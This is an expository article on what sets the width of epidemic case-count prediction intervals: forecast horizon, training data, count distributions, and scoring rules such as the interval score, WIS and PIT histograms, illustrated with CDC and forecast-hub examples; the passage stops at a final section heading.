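# How forecast horizon and training-data volume set the width of epidemic prediction intervals

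## What is a prediction interval for case counts, and what gives it its width?

An epidemic forecast estimates how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths a disease will cause in the coming days or weeks. *Behind the Model*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that hospitals used forecasts of admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic to buy equipment, schedule elective procedures and arrange extra staff. A single number is a poor basis for such decisions, because a hospital that expects 40 patients but might receive 80 needs a different plan from one that expects 40 but might receive 45. Forecasters therefore publish a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the future count with a stated probability, often 95%. The right width depends largely on how far ahead the forecast extends and how much data the forecaster has learned from.

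An October 2026 forecast in CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) put new hospital admissions in the United States at about 3,600 for the week ending October 24, with a range of 2,500 to 5,800. CDC produced this ensemble forecast by combining the forecasts of twelve modelling groups. Under the forecast, the true count is equally likely to fall above or below 3,600, the median. CDC labels the accompanying range for emergency department visits a 95% prediction interval and presents the admissions range in the same way.

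The range extends 1,100 below the median and 2,200 above it. This asymmetry is normal because epidemics grow and shrink by multiplication. On a log scale, where equal distances mean equal percentage changes, the two sides are much closer in length, because the upper end is 1.6 times the median and the median is 1.4 times the lower end.

The range of 2,500 to 5,800 is a prediction interval because it has to cover the number of admissions that hospitals actually report for the week of October 24. A confidence interval is for a parameter, a fixed quantity inside a model that nobody observes directly, such as the expected admissions that week. It describes how well the forecaster knows that average, and it can be much narrower. Suppose weekly admissions in some city vary around a stable average of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and an analyst has 100 independent weeks of data. The 95% confidence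 interval for the average runs from about 98 to 102. The 95% prediction interval for next week runs from about 80 to 120, and a thousand more weeks of data would hardly change it.

### Horizon, level and coverage

The forecast horizon, written h, is the time between the last available observation and the date being forecast. CDC's COVID-19 forecast used admissions up to October 10, so its horizon was two weeks. Conventions for counting horizons differ, which matters when comparing published results. In CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, the repository for its influenza forecasting exercise, teams submit on a Wednesday and count horizons from the following Saturday, although their latest weekly figure is for the Saturday before submission. The hub's "horizon 0" is therefore h = 1 week, and its "horizon 3" is h = 4 weeks.

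Extra inputs can make the meaning of a forecast horizon even less clear. Morris (2024), in *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks*, combined doctors' reports of flu-like illness with web searches, which become available up to 14 days sooner. Morris counts the horizon from the last doctors' report, as is customary, and notes that a "seven days ahead" forecast may therefore use searches made after the target date.

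The nominal level of an interval is its stated probability. Empirical coverage is the share of observations that in fact fell inside such intervals. A forecaster is calibrated if the two agree and overconfident if coverage falls short. (Epidemic modellers also speak of a "calibration period", by which they mean the data used for fitting. The two senses are unrelated.)

Coverage is the share of prediction intervals that contain the count later reported, as two three-week-ahead forecasts of flu hospital admissions illustrate. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) gave a range of 5,400 to 26,800 for the week ending December 27, 2025. Hospitals reported 33,301 admissions, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* for that week, so the count fell outside the interval. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a range of 8,300 to 34,400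 for the week ending November 28, 2026, which contained the count of 17,955 on the tracking site Endemicity's *Influenza* page (2026). Neither range came with a stated probability level, though CDC (2026) drew 95% bands in its flu plots in January 2026.

If both were 95% intervals, coverage across the pair is 50%, but this is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least one of two independent targets about 10% of the time. Coverage becomes informative only over many forecasts. Even then, forecast errors in neighbouring weeks and states are correlated, so a thousand intervals from one winter may amount to far fewer independent tests. Forecasters also use scores that penalise width, because a range from zero to the whole population always contains the true count.

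### How forecast hubs store an interval

Most of the published evidence comes from forecast hubs, projects that collect many teams' forecasts in a common format. Earlier influenza challenges asked teams to divide the possible outcomes into bins and assign a probability to each. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this worked badly for COVID-19, because counts varied so much between places and over time that sensible bins were hard to choose in advance. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for quantiles instead. A quantile is the value below which the count should fall with a given probability, so the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles are the two ends of a central 95% interval. For each place and date, teams submitted the median and both ends of eleven central intervals (10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, then 95% and 98%), which makes 23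 numbers.

Those 23 numbers describe each week separately, so they contain no information about how an error in week one carries over to week two, according to the documentation for the hubs' shared software (Hubverse, *Model output*). If four weekly 95% intervals are drawn as a band, the chance that the whole curve stays inside it can be as low as 80%, not the 95% a reader might assume. This is true even with perfect calibration, and the exact chance depends on how often misses in different weeks occur together. For 2025–26, CDC also accepted sets of 100 simulated paths per forecast, which preserve the link between weeks.

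### Two distributions for counts

Some of an interval's width comes from random variation in the counts. The simplest model of this variation is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events occur independently at a fixed average rate. Its variance equals its mean, $\mu$, so a mean of 100 gives a standard deviation of 10.

Disease counts usually scatter more than that. People infect each other in clusters and hospitals report in batches, so the underlying rate itself varies. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with a dispersion parameter, k:

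$$\text{variance} = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{k}$$

Kowal (2019), in *Integer-Valued Functional Data Analysis for Measles Forecasting*, gives the standard derivation. First draw the week's rate at random from a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu^2/k$. Then draw a Poisson count with that rate. The first term of the formula comes from the Poisson draw and the second from the wandering rate. A small k means a great deal of extra scatter, and as k grows without limit the distribution becomes Poisson. With the mean held at 100, k alone moves the 95% interval a long way:

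| k | Variance | Standard deviation | Central 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (Poisson) | 100 | 10 | 81 to 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 14 | 74 to 129 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 33 | 45 to 174 |
| 1 | 10,100 | 100 | 2 to 370 |

A higher expected count does not always widen the interval, either. An example in Bracher and colleagues compares a forecast with mean 60 and k = 4 to one with mean 80 and k = 10. The standard deviations are 31 and 26.8 respectively, so the forecast with the higher mean is narrower.

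The Poisson and negative binomial distributions differ most when counts are large. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation shrinks as a percentage of the mean, from 10% at a mean of 100 to 1% at 10,000. Under a negative binomial, it never falls below $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the mean, which is 32% for k = 10. If admissions in CDC's COVID-19 forecast were Poisson with a known mean of 3,600, the 95% interval would run from roughly 3,480 to 3,720. The published range is about fourteen times as wide, so nearly all of its width must come from something other than the independent arrival of patients.

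### Where the rest of the width comes from

Let Y be the count that hospitals will report h weeks ahead. Let $\lambda$ be the average report one would expect given the course that transmission actually takes, and let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters. The law of total variance, applied twice, splits the forecast variance into three parts, each worked out given the data so far:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid\lambda,\theta)]+E[\operatorname{Var}(\lambda\mid\theta)]+\operatorname{Var}(E[\lambda\mid\theta])$$

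The first term is observation noise, the random error in how infections become reported counts on a given date. The second is process noise, chance variation in transmission itself. The third is parameter uncertainty, uncertainty about the values of the model's fitted parameters. Kowal's measles model represents the first two separately. Weekly counts scatter around a hidden seasonal curve, and the curve shifts at random from year to year.

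Process noise builds up over time. If chance produces ten extra infections this week, those ten people infect others, and the surplus remains, larger or smaller, several weeks later. Observation noise does not accumulate this way, since a batch of late reports this week has no effect on how many people fall ill next month. But its size depends on the expected count, through the formula above, so observation noise alone widens the interval when cases are forecast to rise.

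The effect of parameter uncertainty usually grows with the horizon too. Suppose a forecaster cannot tell whether weekly admissions are rising by 5% or by 15% a week. From 1,000 admissions, the two rates give 1,050 and 1,150 after one week, a gap of 100. After four weeks they give 1,216 and 1,749, a gap of more than 500.

Many papers on neural networks use a coarser split, into "data" (or aleatoric) uncertainty and "model" (or epistemic) uncertainty. Morris uses this split and holds that model uncertainty should increase with the horizon while data uncertainty is independent of it. The claim about data uncertainty is reasonable for observation noise but wrong for process noise, since a forecaster who knew every parameter exactly would still be less sure of week four than of week one. The two kinds of noise are hard to tell apart from one-week errors alone, because both look like scatter. A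 model that treats process noise as observation noise can have a good interval at one week and a much too narrow one at four.

Of the three parts, only parameter uncertainty reliably shrinks as the amount of relevant data grows. In a small worked example from Morris, the data come from a straight line plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the model estimates the line. Within the range of the data, uncertainty about the line adds a standard deviation of 0.44 with 10 training points and 0.14 with 100. This matches the usual rule that such uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

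Ten times the data removed two thirds of the parameter uncertainty but narrowed the prediction interval by only about 8%, because noise and parameter uncertainty combine by adding their variances, not their standard deviations. Using the true noise level, the total standard deviation fell from 1.09 to 1.01. At a point ten times further out than the edge of the training data, the 10-point model's uncertainty about the line rose to 4.85, so more data would have narrowed the interval a great deal there.

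More data can also widen an interval, because they improve a forecaster's estimate of the noise without reducing the noise itself. In the same example, the estimate was too small when there were few training points, because a line fitted to a handful of points passes close to them. The estimate rose towards the true value as points were added.

### What the split leaves out

All three terms in the formula assume that the model's form is correct. If the form is wrong, or the epidemic has changed since the training data were collected, the forecast contains structural error, which none of the terms measures. The name "model uncertainty" can mislead here, because in deep learning, as Morris notes, it "ignores the structure of the model" and covers only its parameters. A model trained on a long history can have almost no parameter uncertainty and still be badly wrong if the relationship it estimated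 no longer holds.

A change in the flu virus may have had this effect in the 2025–26 season. By the end of December, CDC had genetically characterised 389 of the season's influenza A(H3N2) viruses, and 90% belonged to one group, subclade K. Antibodies raised against the vaccine's H3N2 strain recognised only 3 of 59 tested viruses well. A model fitted to earlier winters could easily underestimate the growth rate of such a virus. That may be why the December interval missed, but a single miss could also be bad luck. CDC warns in general terms that its ensembles "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends".

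### Four things that "more data" can mean

A learned forecaster is any model whose parameters come from data, such as a regression line or a neural network. Claims that more training data makes such a forecaster more certain are hard to assess without knowing which data are meant.

The simplest way to add training data is to use a longer local series, with more past weeks from the same place. The square-root rule describes this case, but it assumes independent observations, and weekly counts are far from independent. CDC's national series of COVID-19 admissions begins in August 2020 and had about 300 usable weeks by October 2026, covering six winters. The effective sample size is closer to 300 for learning how one week follows another, but only six for learning how winters differ.

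A forecaster can also pool series by fitting one model to many places, several diseases or simulated epidemics. FluSight covers the fifty states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, so pooling them gives about fifty times as many rows of data, but not fifty times as many independent winters, because the same viruses reach all these places in the same season. Pooling also assumes that the series have something in common. To the extent that they do not, it reduces parameter uncertainty but adds structural error.

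A pretrained model has already been fitted to a large collection of other series, so giving it more history often means lengthening its input, for example from one year of local counts to three, without refitting it. The square-root rule does not apply in that case because the parameters do not change. A longer input may still narrow the interval, for instance by revealing a seasonal pattern, but whether it should, and by how much, depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

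Finally, held-out errors are the forecaster's past misses on data it did not train on. Conformal prediction sets the interval's width directly from them. In its simplest form, a 95% interval extends on either side of the forecast by a distance that about 95% of the held-out errors did not exceed. A finite interval at that level needs at least 19 errors, and with exactly 19, the largest error sets the width. Adding more errors makes the width vary less from one sample to the next, but it doesn't generally improve the forecasts themselves. If the first few errors came from a quiet summer, adding more should widen the interval.

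## How can one tell whether an interval on counts is too narrow or too wide?

Low empirical coverage can reveal that intervals are too narrow. Coverage is much less useful for finding 95% intervals that are too wide, because it can exceed 95% by at most five percentage points, however wide the intervals are.

*Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (Pathak and Chakraborty, 2026) contains an extreme example of intervals that are too wide. The paper forecasts daily COVID-19 cases in Belgium's ten provinces and Brussels. One of its comparison models is GpGp, a fast version of Gaussian process regression, which is a standard method for interpolating across space and time. GpGp's 95% intervals covered 100% of the observations at 30, 60 and 90 days. The 30-day intervals were too wide for hospital planning, averaging about 6,800 cases in areas whose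 mean daily counts over the whole dataset ranged from 119 to 878.

### Scoring width and misses together

The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width. For a central interval with ends l and u, nominal level 1 − α and observed count y, Bracher and colleagues give it as

$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

where **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. At the 95% level, α is 0.05, so each case by which the interval misses costs 40.

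Suppose one forecaster issues the interval [46, 219] and another issues [34, 293], and hospitals later report 250 admissions. The first interval is 173 wide and misses the count by 31, so it scores 173 + 40 × 31 = 1,413. The second contains the count, so its score is just its width, 259. Lower scores are better. If hospitals report 150 instead, both intervals contain the count, and the narrower one scores better, with 173 against 259. If 150 and 250 were the only possible counts, the wider interval would have the better average score whenever 250 occurred more than about 7% of the time.

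Raising the upper end of the interval by one case adds 1 to the score for the extra width, but takes 2/α off the penalty whenever the count lies above that end. This improves the expected score until the probability of such a count falls to α/2, which is 2.5% for a 95% interval. The same argument applies to the lower end, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the interval that, in their own view, leaves a 2.5% probability on each side. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

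Pathak and Chakraborty use the interval score, which they call the Winkler score. In Belgium at 30 days, GpGp scored 6,796, nearly all of it from the width of its intervals. GCEN, one of the neural networks they designed, scored a better 561 although it covered only 86% of observations. They call coverage a misleading metric, which is fair for GpGp, but low coverage is still informative. On Japanese tuberculosis data six months ahead, GCEN's 95% intervals covered 63% of observations and scored 79, while those of DeepAR, an older neural network, covered 94% and scored a better 48.

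The weighted interval score (WIS) combines all the intervals and the median that a team submits to a forecast hub. With K intervals and median m, it is

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Multiplying by α/2 cancels the 2/α in the penalty, so at every level a miss adds its distance from the interval to the weighted score. Each unit of width adds 0.025 for the 95% interval and 0.45 for the 10% interval. If a forecaster supplies only a median, the WIS reduces to the absolute error. With many evenly spaced intervals, it approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a full forecast distribution and the observed value. Evaluators can also split the WIS into three parts: width, forecasts that were too high and forecasts that were too low.

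The WIS is a weaker test of width than its name suggests. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution, and a forecaster has the right median but the wrong spread. The expected scores, using the hubs' 23 quantiles for the WIS, are then as follows:

| Width of the intervals | Coverage at the 95% level | Interval score at the 95% level | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the correct width | 67% | 90% worse | 11% worse |
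| Correct | 95% | Best possible | Best possible |
| Twice the correct width | 99.99% | 68% worse | 18% worse |

A forecaster whose 95% intervals miss a third of the time has a WIS only about a tenth worse, and a slightly better median could make up for that. A good WIS is therefore weak evidence that the outer intervals are wide enough. The interval score and coverage at the 95% level are better evidence.

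The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed count, penalizes surprising counts more heavily than the WIS does. Bracher and colleagues compare the two scores on the two negative binomial forecasts described earlier, a wider one with mean 60 and a narrower one with mean 80. If the observed count is 190, far above both means, the wider forecast has the better log score (−9.37 against −9.69, where higher is better). The narrower forecast has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles are closer to 190.

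Bracher and colleagues think the WIS gives the more sensible ranking here. A planner who prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds under the narrower forecast and 118 under the wider one. But they accept that the log score may be more suitable if a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which documents a scoring package, also warns that the CRPS can be "quite lenient towards extreme mispredictions". Hubs largely have to use the WIS, because the log score requires the probability of each individual count, which 23 quantiles do not determine.

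### What whole numbers do to coverage

Even a perfect forecaster cannot always match the nominal level, because counts are whole numbers. Suppose weekly deaths in a small county follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and the forecaster knows this. The central 95% interval runs from 0 to 5. It covers 98.3% of outcomes, but it cannot end at 4 because more than 2.5% of outcomes would then lie above it. The excess coverage is larger for the inner intervals. The 50% interval runs from 1 to 3 and covers 72%, and the 10% interval contains only the number 2 but covers 27%.

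Intervals on small counts therefore normally cover more than their nominal level, which does not mean they are too wide. If a forecaster's 50% intervals covered exactly 50% of outcomes in counties like this one, they would be too narrow. The excess coverage shrinks as counts grow. For a Poisson mean of 100, the 95% interval of 81 to 120 covers about 95% of outcomes.

Combining forecasts can instead make intervals on counts too narrow. The first US ensemble forecast of COVID-19 deaths, which began in April 2020, averaged the interval ends of between 6 and 20 models, so its own ends were seldom whole numbers. If most models put the lower end at zero deaths and one put it at 1, the average was slightly above zero, and a week without deaths counted as a miss. The ensemble's builders therefore also evaluated a version that rounded each lower end down and each upper end up to a whole number.

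Rounding the intervals substantially changed their measured coverage. The evaluation included 2,512 ensemble forecasts for the weeks ending May 23 to July 25, 2020. Depending on the horizon, the original 95% intervals covered 87–90% of observations and the rounded ones 92–96%. Rounding turned a miss into a hit at the 95% level for 120 forecasts, but 99 of those were for weeks with no new deaths, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether the intervals were wide enough where many people were dying. Coverage of the 50% intervals rose from 50–55% to 57–65%, as one would expect with many small counts.

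### Where each observation falls in its forecast

The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole forecast distribution, whereas coverage at one level leaves most of it out. The PIT value of an observation y is F(y), the probability that the forecast distribution F gave to values at or below y. An observation at the forecast median has a PIT value of 0.5, and one at the upper end of the 95% interval has a value of 0.975.

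For continuous quantities, the PIT values of a perfect forecaster are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of observations should fall in each tenth of the distribution, so their histogram should be roughly flat. Intervals that are too narrow leave too many observations in the tails, which makes the histogram U-shaped, while intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. A sloped histogram means the forecasts were generally too high or too low.

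With counts, the histogram is not flat even for a perfect forecaster. In the county with a mean of 2 deaths, F jumps from 0.406 at one death to 0.677 at two, and no observation can have a PIT value in between. One remedy is to choose a random point inside the jump:

$$u=F(y-1)+v\,[F(y)-F(y-1)]$$

where v is a random number drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and F(−1) is 0. A week with two deaths then gets a value somewhere between 0.406 and 0.677. Anyone copying the formula should check where it starts. In a study of Ebola forecasts, *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, the printed version begins from F(y) instead of F(y − 1), which can produce values above 1.

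The randomised version gives a slightly different histogram each time. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a version without the random draw. The evaluator spreads each observation's weight evenly over the jump from F(y − 1) to F(y), then averages over all forecasts. With ten bars, a week with two deaths adds 35% of its weight to the bar from 0.4 to 0.5, 37% to the next and 28% to the one after that. For a perfect forecaster the bars are level on average, because a count with probability p has a jump of length p, so more likely counts spread their weight over a longer stretch.

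Both versions have the same expected shape. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that repeating the random draws infinitely often and averaging the results would give the version without randomness. Removing the noise from the draws also makes statistical tests better at detecting a wrong model.

A flat histogram is necessary for calibration but not sufficient, as *Calibration diagnostics for point process models via the probability integral transform* (2013) notes. A forecaster could ignore the current state of the epidemic and issue the same distribution every week, taken from the past ten years of counts. If the next ten years resemble the last ten, the histogram will be flat and coverage will be correct at every level, but the intervals will be far too wide in summer and will miss many of the winter peaks. Evaluators can detect this by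 drawing separate histograms for different seasons, or by comparing interval scores with those of a forecaster who uses recent data.

Pathak and Chakraborty plotted PIT values for their three models and found the pattern typical of intervals that are too narrow. They describe it as the mark of a "high-precision forecasting approach" with "a degree of overconfidence". Overconfidence is the better description, because the 95% intervals from one of the models, STEN, covered only 22% of Belgian observations at 60 days.

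### Comparing large places with small ones

An interval 500 admissions wide would be very narrow for the whole United States but too wide to be useful for a small town. If counts are negative binomial with k = 10, the interval's width and the expected WIS are both almost a hundred times as large at a mean of 10,000 as at a mean of 100, even when the forecaster is equally skilful in both places. The average WIS over all places therefore mostly reflects the largest ones.

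Dividing each interval's width by the median overcorrects for differences in count size where Poisson noise dominates. Forecasts for small places then look bad only because their counts are noisier in percentage terms.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend replacing every forecast quantile and observation x with log(x + 1), where the 1 is added because zero has no logarithm, and then computing the WIS as usual. The transformation preserves the order of values, so observations inside an interval stay inside it and coverage does not change. An interval's width becomes the log of the ratio between its upper and lower ends, after adding 1 to each. The interval [46, 219] therefore has a width of log(220/47) = 1.54, as does any other interval with the same ratio.

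The log scale also measures misses as ratios instead of differences. If the count is 438, twice the upper end of [46, 219], the penalty on the natural scale is 40 × 219 = 8,760. If the count is 23, half the lower end, the penalty is 920. On the log scale the two penalties are almost equal, at 27.6 and 26.9.

Bosse and colleagues give three reasons for preferring the log scale. First, errors in logarithms are close to percentage errors, which are easier to compare between places. Second, they measure how well a forecaster predicted the growth rate, since the error after t weeks is t times the error in the average weekly rate. On the natural scale, overestimating growth is penalized more than underestimating it by the same amount. An error of 0.05 in the weekly rate makes the forecast after four weeks about 22% too high or 18% too low. Third, if the standard deviation is proportional to the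 mean, as it nearly is for large negative binomial counts, a perfect forecaster's expected score on the log scale is the same for every size of count.

To check the third reason, Bosse and colleagues used seven models' forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 countries from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, covering March 2021 to December 2022. They removed about 13% of observations, which the hub had flagged as anomalies. For the hub ensemble's two-week-ahead case forecasts, a tenfold larger forecast had a WIS about 7.5 times as large. This is close to the tenfold increase that would make the logarithm the ideal correction, and well above the roughly threefold increase that would favour a square root. After the log transformation, the expected scores for forecasts of 10 and 100,000 cases differed by a factor of only about two.

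Changing the scale had little effect on model rankings for any single target, but it considerably changed rankings based on averages. The ensemble ranked first on both scales. The hub's simple baseline model did worse on the log scale because its intervals often reached zero.

The method's main practical weakness is that, when counts are small, the score depends partly on an arbitrary choice of the constant added before taking logs. On the log(x + 1) scale, an interval from 0 to 20 has a width of 3.04, while an interval from 2,000 to 4,000 has a width of only 0.69. Adding 10 instead of 1 cuts the first width to 1.10, and adding 0.001 raises it to 9.90. In the European data, adding 0.001 gave the smallest countries the most weight. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the constant makes little difference when counts are more than five times its size, but many weekly death counts are smaller than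 that.

Researchers also disagree about what scores are for. Bracher and colleagues think large counts should dominate, since that is where most people fall ill. Scoring on the log scale gives more weight to the early rise of a wave, when counts are low and a warning is most useful, and less to overshooting at the peak. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) adopted the log scale partly because it reduces the influence of the extreme forecasts that models often produce during exponential growth. But a wildly high upper end is one way an interval can be too wide, so reducing its influence hides some of the excess width.

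*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) raises a more basic objection. In its example, the CRPS ranks one of two wind speed forecasts higher, but the ranking reverses when both are converted into wind power, though the conversion adds no information. The log score's ranking cannot reverse in this way. The paper concludes that a score with this defect is questionable for decision support. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge the log score's advantage but treat the choice of scale as a choice about which errors matter, and they recommend scoring on both scales. That seems reasonable, as long as evaluators do not choose the scale after seeing which one favours their model.

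Taking the logarithm of the score, instead of the counts, makes the score improper and rewards intervals that are too narrow. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, a forecaster who knew that the true spread was 1 would have got the best expected score by reporting 0.9.

### How much evidence is behind a coverage figure

The 2,512 forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were not independent, so they measure coverage less precisely than 2,512 independent forecasts would. They covered only nine weeks. Each death count was the target of four forecasts, made one, two, three and four weeks earlier, and a national change in behaviour or reporting affected many states at once. If the forecasts had been independent, the standard error of a 95% coverage figure would be √(0.95 × 0.05/2,512), or 0.4 percentage points, and the margin of error would be about 0.9 points either way.

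By a standard approximation, n forecasts in groups of m carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between hits and misses within a group. The 2,512 forecasts fall into nine weekly groups of about 280. If ρ is just 0.05, they carry as much information as about 170 independent forecasts. The margin of error then rises to more than three percentage points, so coverage of 92% is compatible with perfect calibration.

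Even this is optimistic, because it treats the nine weeks as independent. Two four-week-ahead forecasts made a week apart share three weeks of future transmission. If growth suddenly speeds up, the four successive forecasts made before the change may all miss for the same reason. Misses at long horizons therefore come in runs, so coverage measured at four weeks rests on less evidence than coverage measured at one week, even if the number of forecasts is the same.

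Evaluators can reduce the problem by using only every fourth forecast date, or by estimating the margin of error from blocks of consecutive weeks instead of single forecasts. Comparing two models is harder. Bracher and colleagues point out that the Diebold–Mariano test, the usual test for a difference in forecast skill, has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for many places at once. PIT histograms are also limited when the series depend on one another, and *A Bayesian mixture model for Poisson network autoregression* treats them as only indicative in that case.

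The Belgian results are an extreme example of this dependence. Pathak and Chakraborty tested their models for each horizon on the final stretch of the data, so the 30-day figures rest on 330 daily counts from eleven areas in one month. They report a standard deviation of 0.01 for GCEN's coverage of 86%, but they calculated it by drawing 50 sets of forecasts from one trained model and checking them all against that same month. It therefore measures the randomness of the draws, not how much coverage would vary from month to month.

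## How fast should an interval widen as the forecast looks further ahead?

How much wider an eight-week interval should be than a one-week interval depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. Uncertainty about reporting errors hardly grows with the horizon, but an error in the estimated growth rate compounds every week.

The patterns are easiest to derive on the log scale, where multiplication becomes addition. The growth rate is the weekly change in the log count, so a rate of 0.1 means about 10.5% more cases each week. $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the log count h weeks ahead, given the data so far. If errors in the log count are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from the median divided by $e^{1.96\sigma_h}$ to the median times $e^{1.96\sigma_h}$.

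### Four patterns of widening

Suppose first that the underlying level of cases is constant and known, and that reports scatter around it independently from week to week. The report eight weeks from now is then no harder to predict than next week's, so $\sigma_h$ is the same at every horizon.

If the log count instead follows a random walk, it moves each week by an independent random step with standard deviation $s$. The variances of independent steps add, so the variance after $h$ weeks is $hs^2$ and the standard deviation is $s\sqrt{h}$. The interval widens more slowly than the horizon lengthens because upward and downward steps partly cancel.

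If the growth rate is constant but unknown, the forecast adds the same error to the log count every week, so the errors don't cancel. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the rate has standard deviation $\tau$, then the error in the log count $h$ weeks ahead has standard deviation $\sigma_h=\tau h$.

Finally, the growth rate may itself drift at random, for instance because people gradually change their behaviour. Let it start at a known value and take an independent step each week with standard deviation q. The first step alters growth in all h weeks, the second in h − 1 of them, and the last only in the final week. The variance is therefore

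$$\sigma_h^2=q^2(1^2+2^2+\dots+h^2)=q^2\,\frac{h(h+1)(2h+1)}{6}$$

For large h this is close to $q^2h^3/3$, so the standard deviation grows roughly as h to the power 3/2.

The table applies all four patterns to an epidemic with 100 cases a week and median growth of zero.

| What the forecaster is unsure about | 1 week | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reporting noise, SD 0.4 | 46 to 219 | 46 to 219 | 46 to 219 |
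| Random-walk steps in the log count, SD 0.2 a week | 68 to 148 | 46 to 219 | 33 to 303 |
| A constant growth rate, SD 0.1 | 82 to 122 | 46 to 219 | 21 to 480 |
| Steps in the growth rate, SD 0.1 a week | 82 to 122 | 34 to 293 | 6 to 1,640 |

Three of the four models give the same interval at four weeks, so checking forecasts only at that horizon cannot distinguish them. The choice between them matters at longer horizons. If the growth rate is constant but unknown and the forecaster assumes a random walk, 95% intervals that are perfectly calibrated at four weeks will cover only 83% of outcomes at eight weeks.

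All these intervals are symmetric on the log scale but not in case counts. With an unknown growth rate, the eight-week interval extends 79 cases below the median of 100 and 380 above it, because its limits are the median divided by 4.8 and multiplied by 4.8. The mean also rises further above the median as the interval widens. It equals the median times $e^{\sigma_h^2/2}$, so at eight weeks it is 138 cases with the unknown growth rate and 277 with the drifting one, which has the same median.

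Standard forecasting formulas contain the same patterns. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives the error variance for exponential smoothing, a method that averages the latest observation with the previous forecast:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_h)=[1+(h-1)\alpha^2]\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the one-week error variance and $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest observation. If $\alpha$ is 0, the width is the same at every horizon, and if $\alpha$ is 1, the formula is that of a random walk. In between, $\alpha$ is the share of each week's surprise that the forecaster expects to last.

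A version with a trend adds a second weight, $\beta$, for the share of each surprise that changes the slope. The formula in *7.7 Forecasting with ETS models*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, then includes the term $\beta^2h(h-1)(2h-1)/6$. This term contains the same sum of squares as for the drifting growth rate, with $h-1$ in place of $h$ because a surprise changes the slope only from the following week.

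Real forecasts mix several kinds of uncertainty, and if these are independent their variances add. With random-walk steps of 0.2 and an unknown growth rate with standard deviation 0.1, the random walk contributes more variance until four weeks, when the two are equal, and the growth rate contributes more after that. The combined interval is 33 to 303 at four weeks and 15 to 682 at eight.

### Why width can level off or shrink

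The interval of 6 to 1,640 is so wide partly because the model lets the growth rate wander freely. In real epidemics, growth slows as susceptible people run short and frightened people stay at home. If half of the growth rate's departure from zero fades each week, the same weekly shocks of 0.1 give an eight-week interval of 37 to 268. Over long horizons, the width on the log scale then grows with the square root of h, because each shock eventually stops affecting growth and leaves a fixed change in the log count.

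The interval eventually stops widening if the log count tends to return to a normal level. If the random walk with steps of 0.2 is changed so that each week's departure from 100 cases shrinks by a fifth before the next step, the interval is 55 to 181 at four weeks, 53 to 190 at eight, and never wider than about 52 to 192. Near that limit, the forecast gives the normal range for the disease and contains almost no information about the current state of the epidemic. *STAT 520*, a set of university lecture slides by Hitchcock, covers an extreme case in which each surprise carries over only to the next observation, so the variance stops growing after the second step.

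Prediction intervals for seasonal diseases can also level off. A forecaster who predicts each week's count from the same week last year makes errors of the same typical size one week ahead and fifty weeks ahead. According to the formula in *3.5 Prediction intervals*, from the same textbook, the standard deviation stays constant until the horizon passes a full year, then rises by 41%. Levelling off is still an assumption about the future, and a new variant can make it wrong.

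Intervals for a seasonal disease may even narrow as the forecast looks further ahead. Chatfield notes that when seasonal effects multiply the level, intervals tend to be wider near a seasonal peak and need not widen steadily. In Kowal's forecast of measles in Texas in 1961, made after the first nine weeks of the year, the 95% intervals widened for the peak months from March to July, narrowed until November and widened again in December. An interval for November was therefore narrower than one for May, even though November was six months further ahead.

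In a declining wave, the interval for case counts can also narrow as the forecast looks further ahead, even though percentage uncertainty keeps growing. Suppose an epidemic has 1,000 cases a week, a median growth rate of −0.3 and random-walk steps of 0.2. The 95% interval is 501 to 1,096 cases at one week, 138 to 660 at four and 30 to 275 at eight. Its width falls from about 600 cases to 245, while the ratio of its upper end to its lower end rises from 2.2 to 9.2. The forecast therefore becomes more precise for planning beds but less precise for estimating the growth rate.

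### How much chance in transmission contributes

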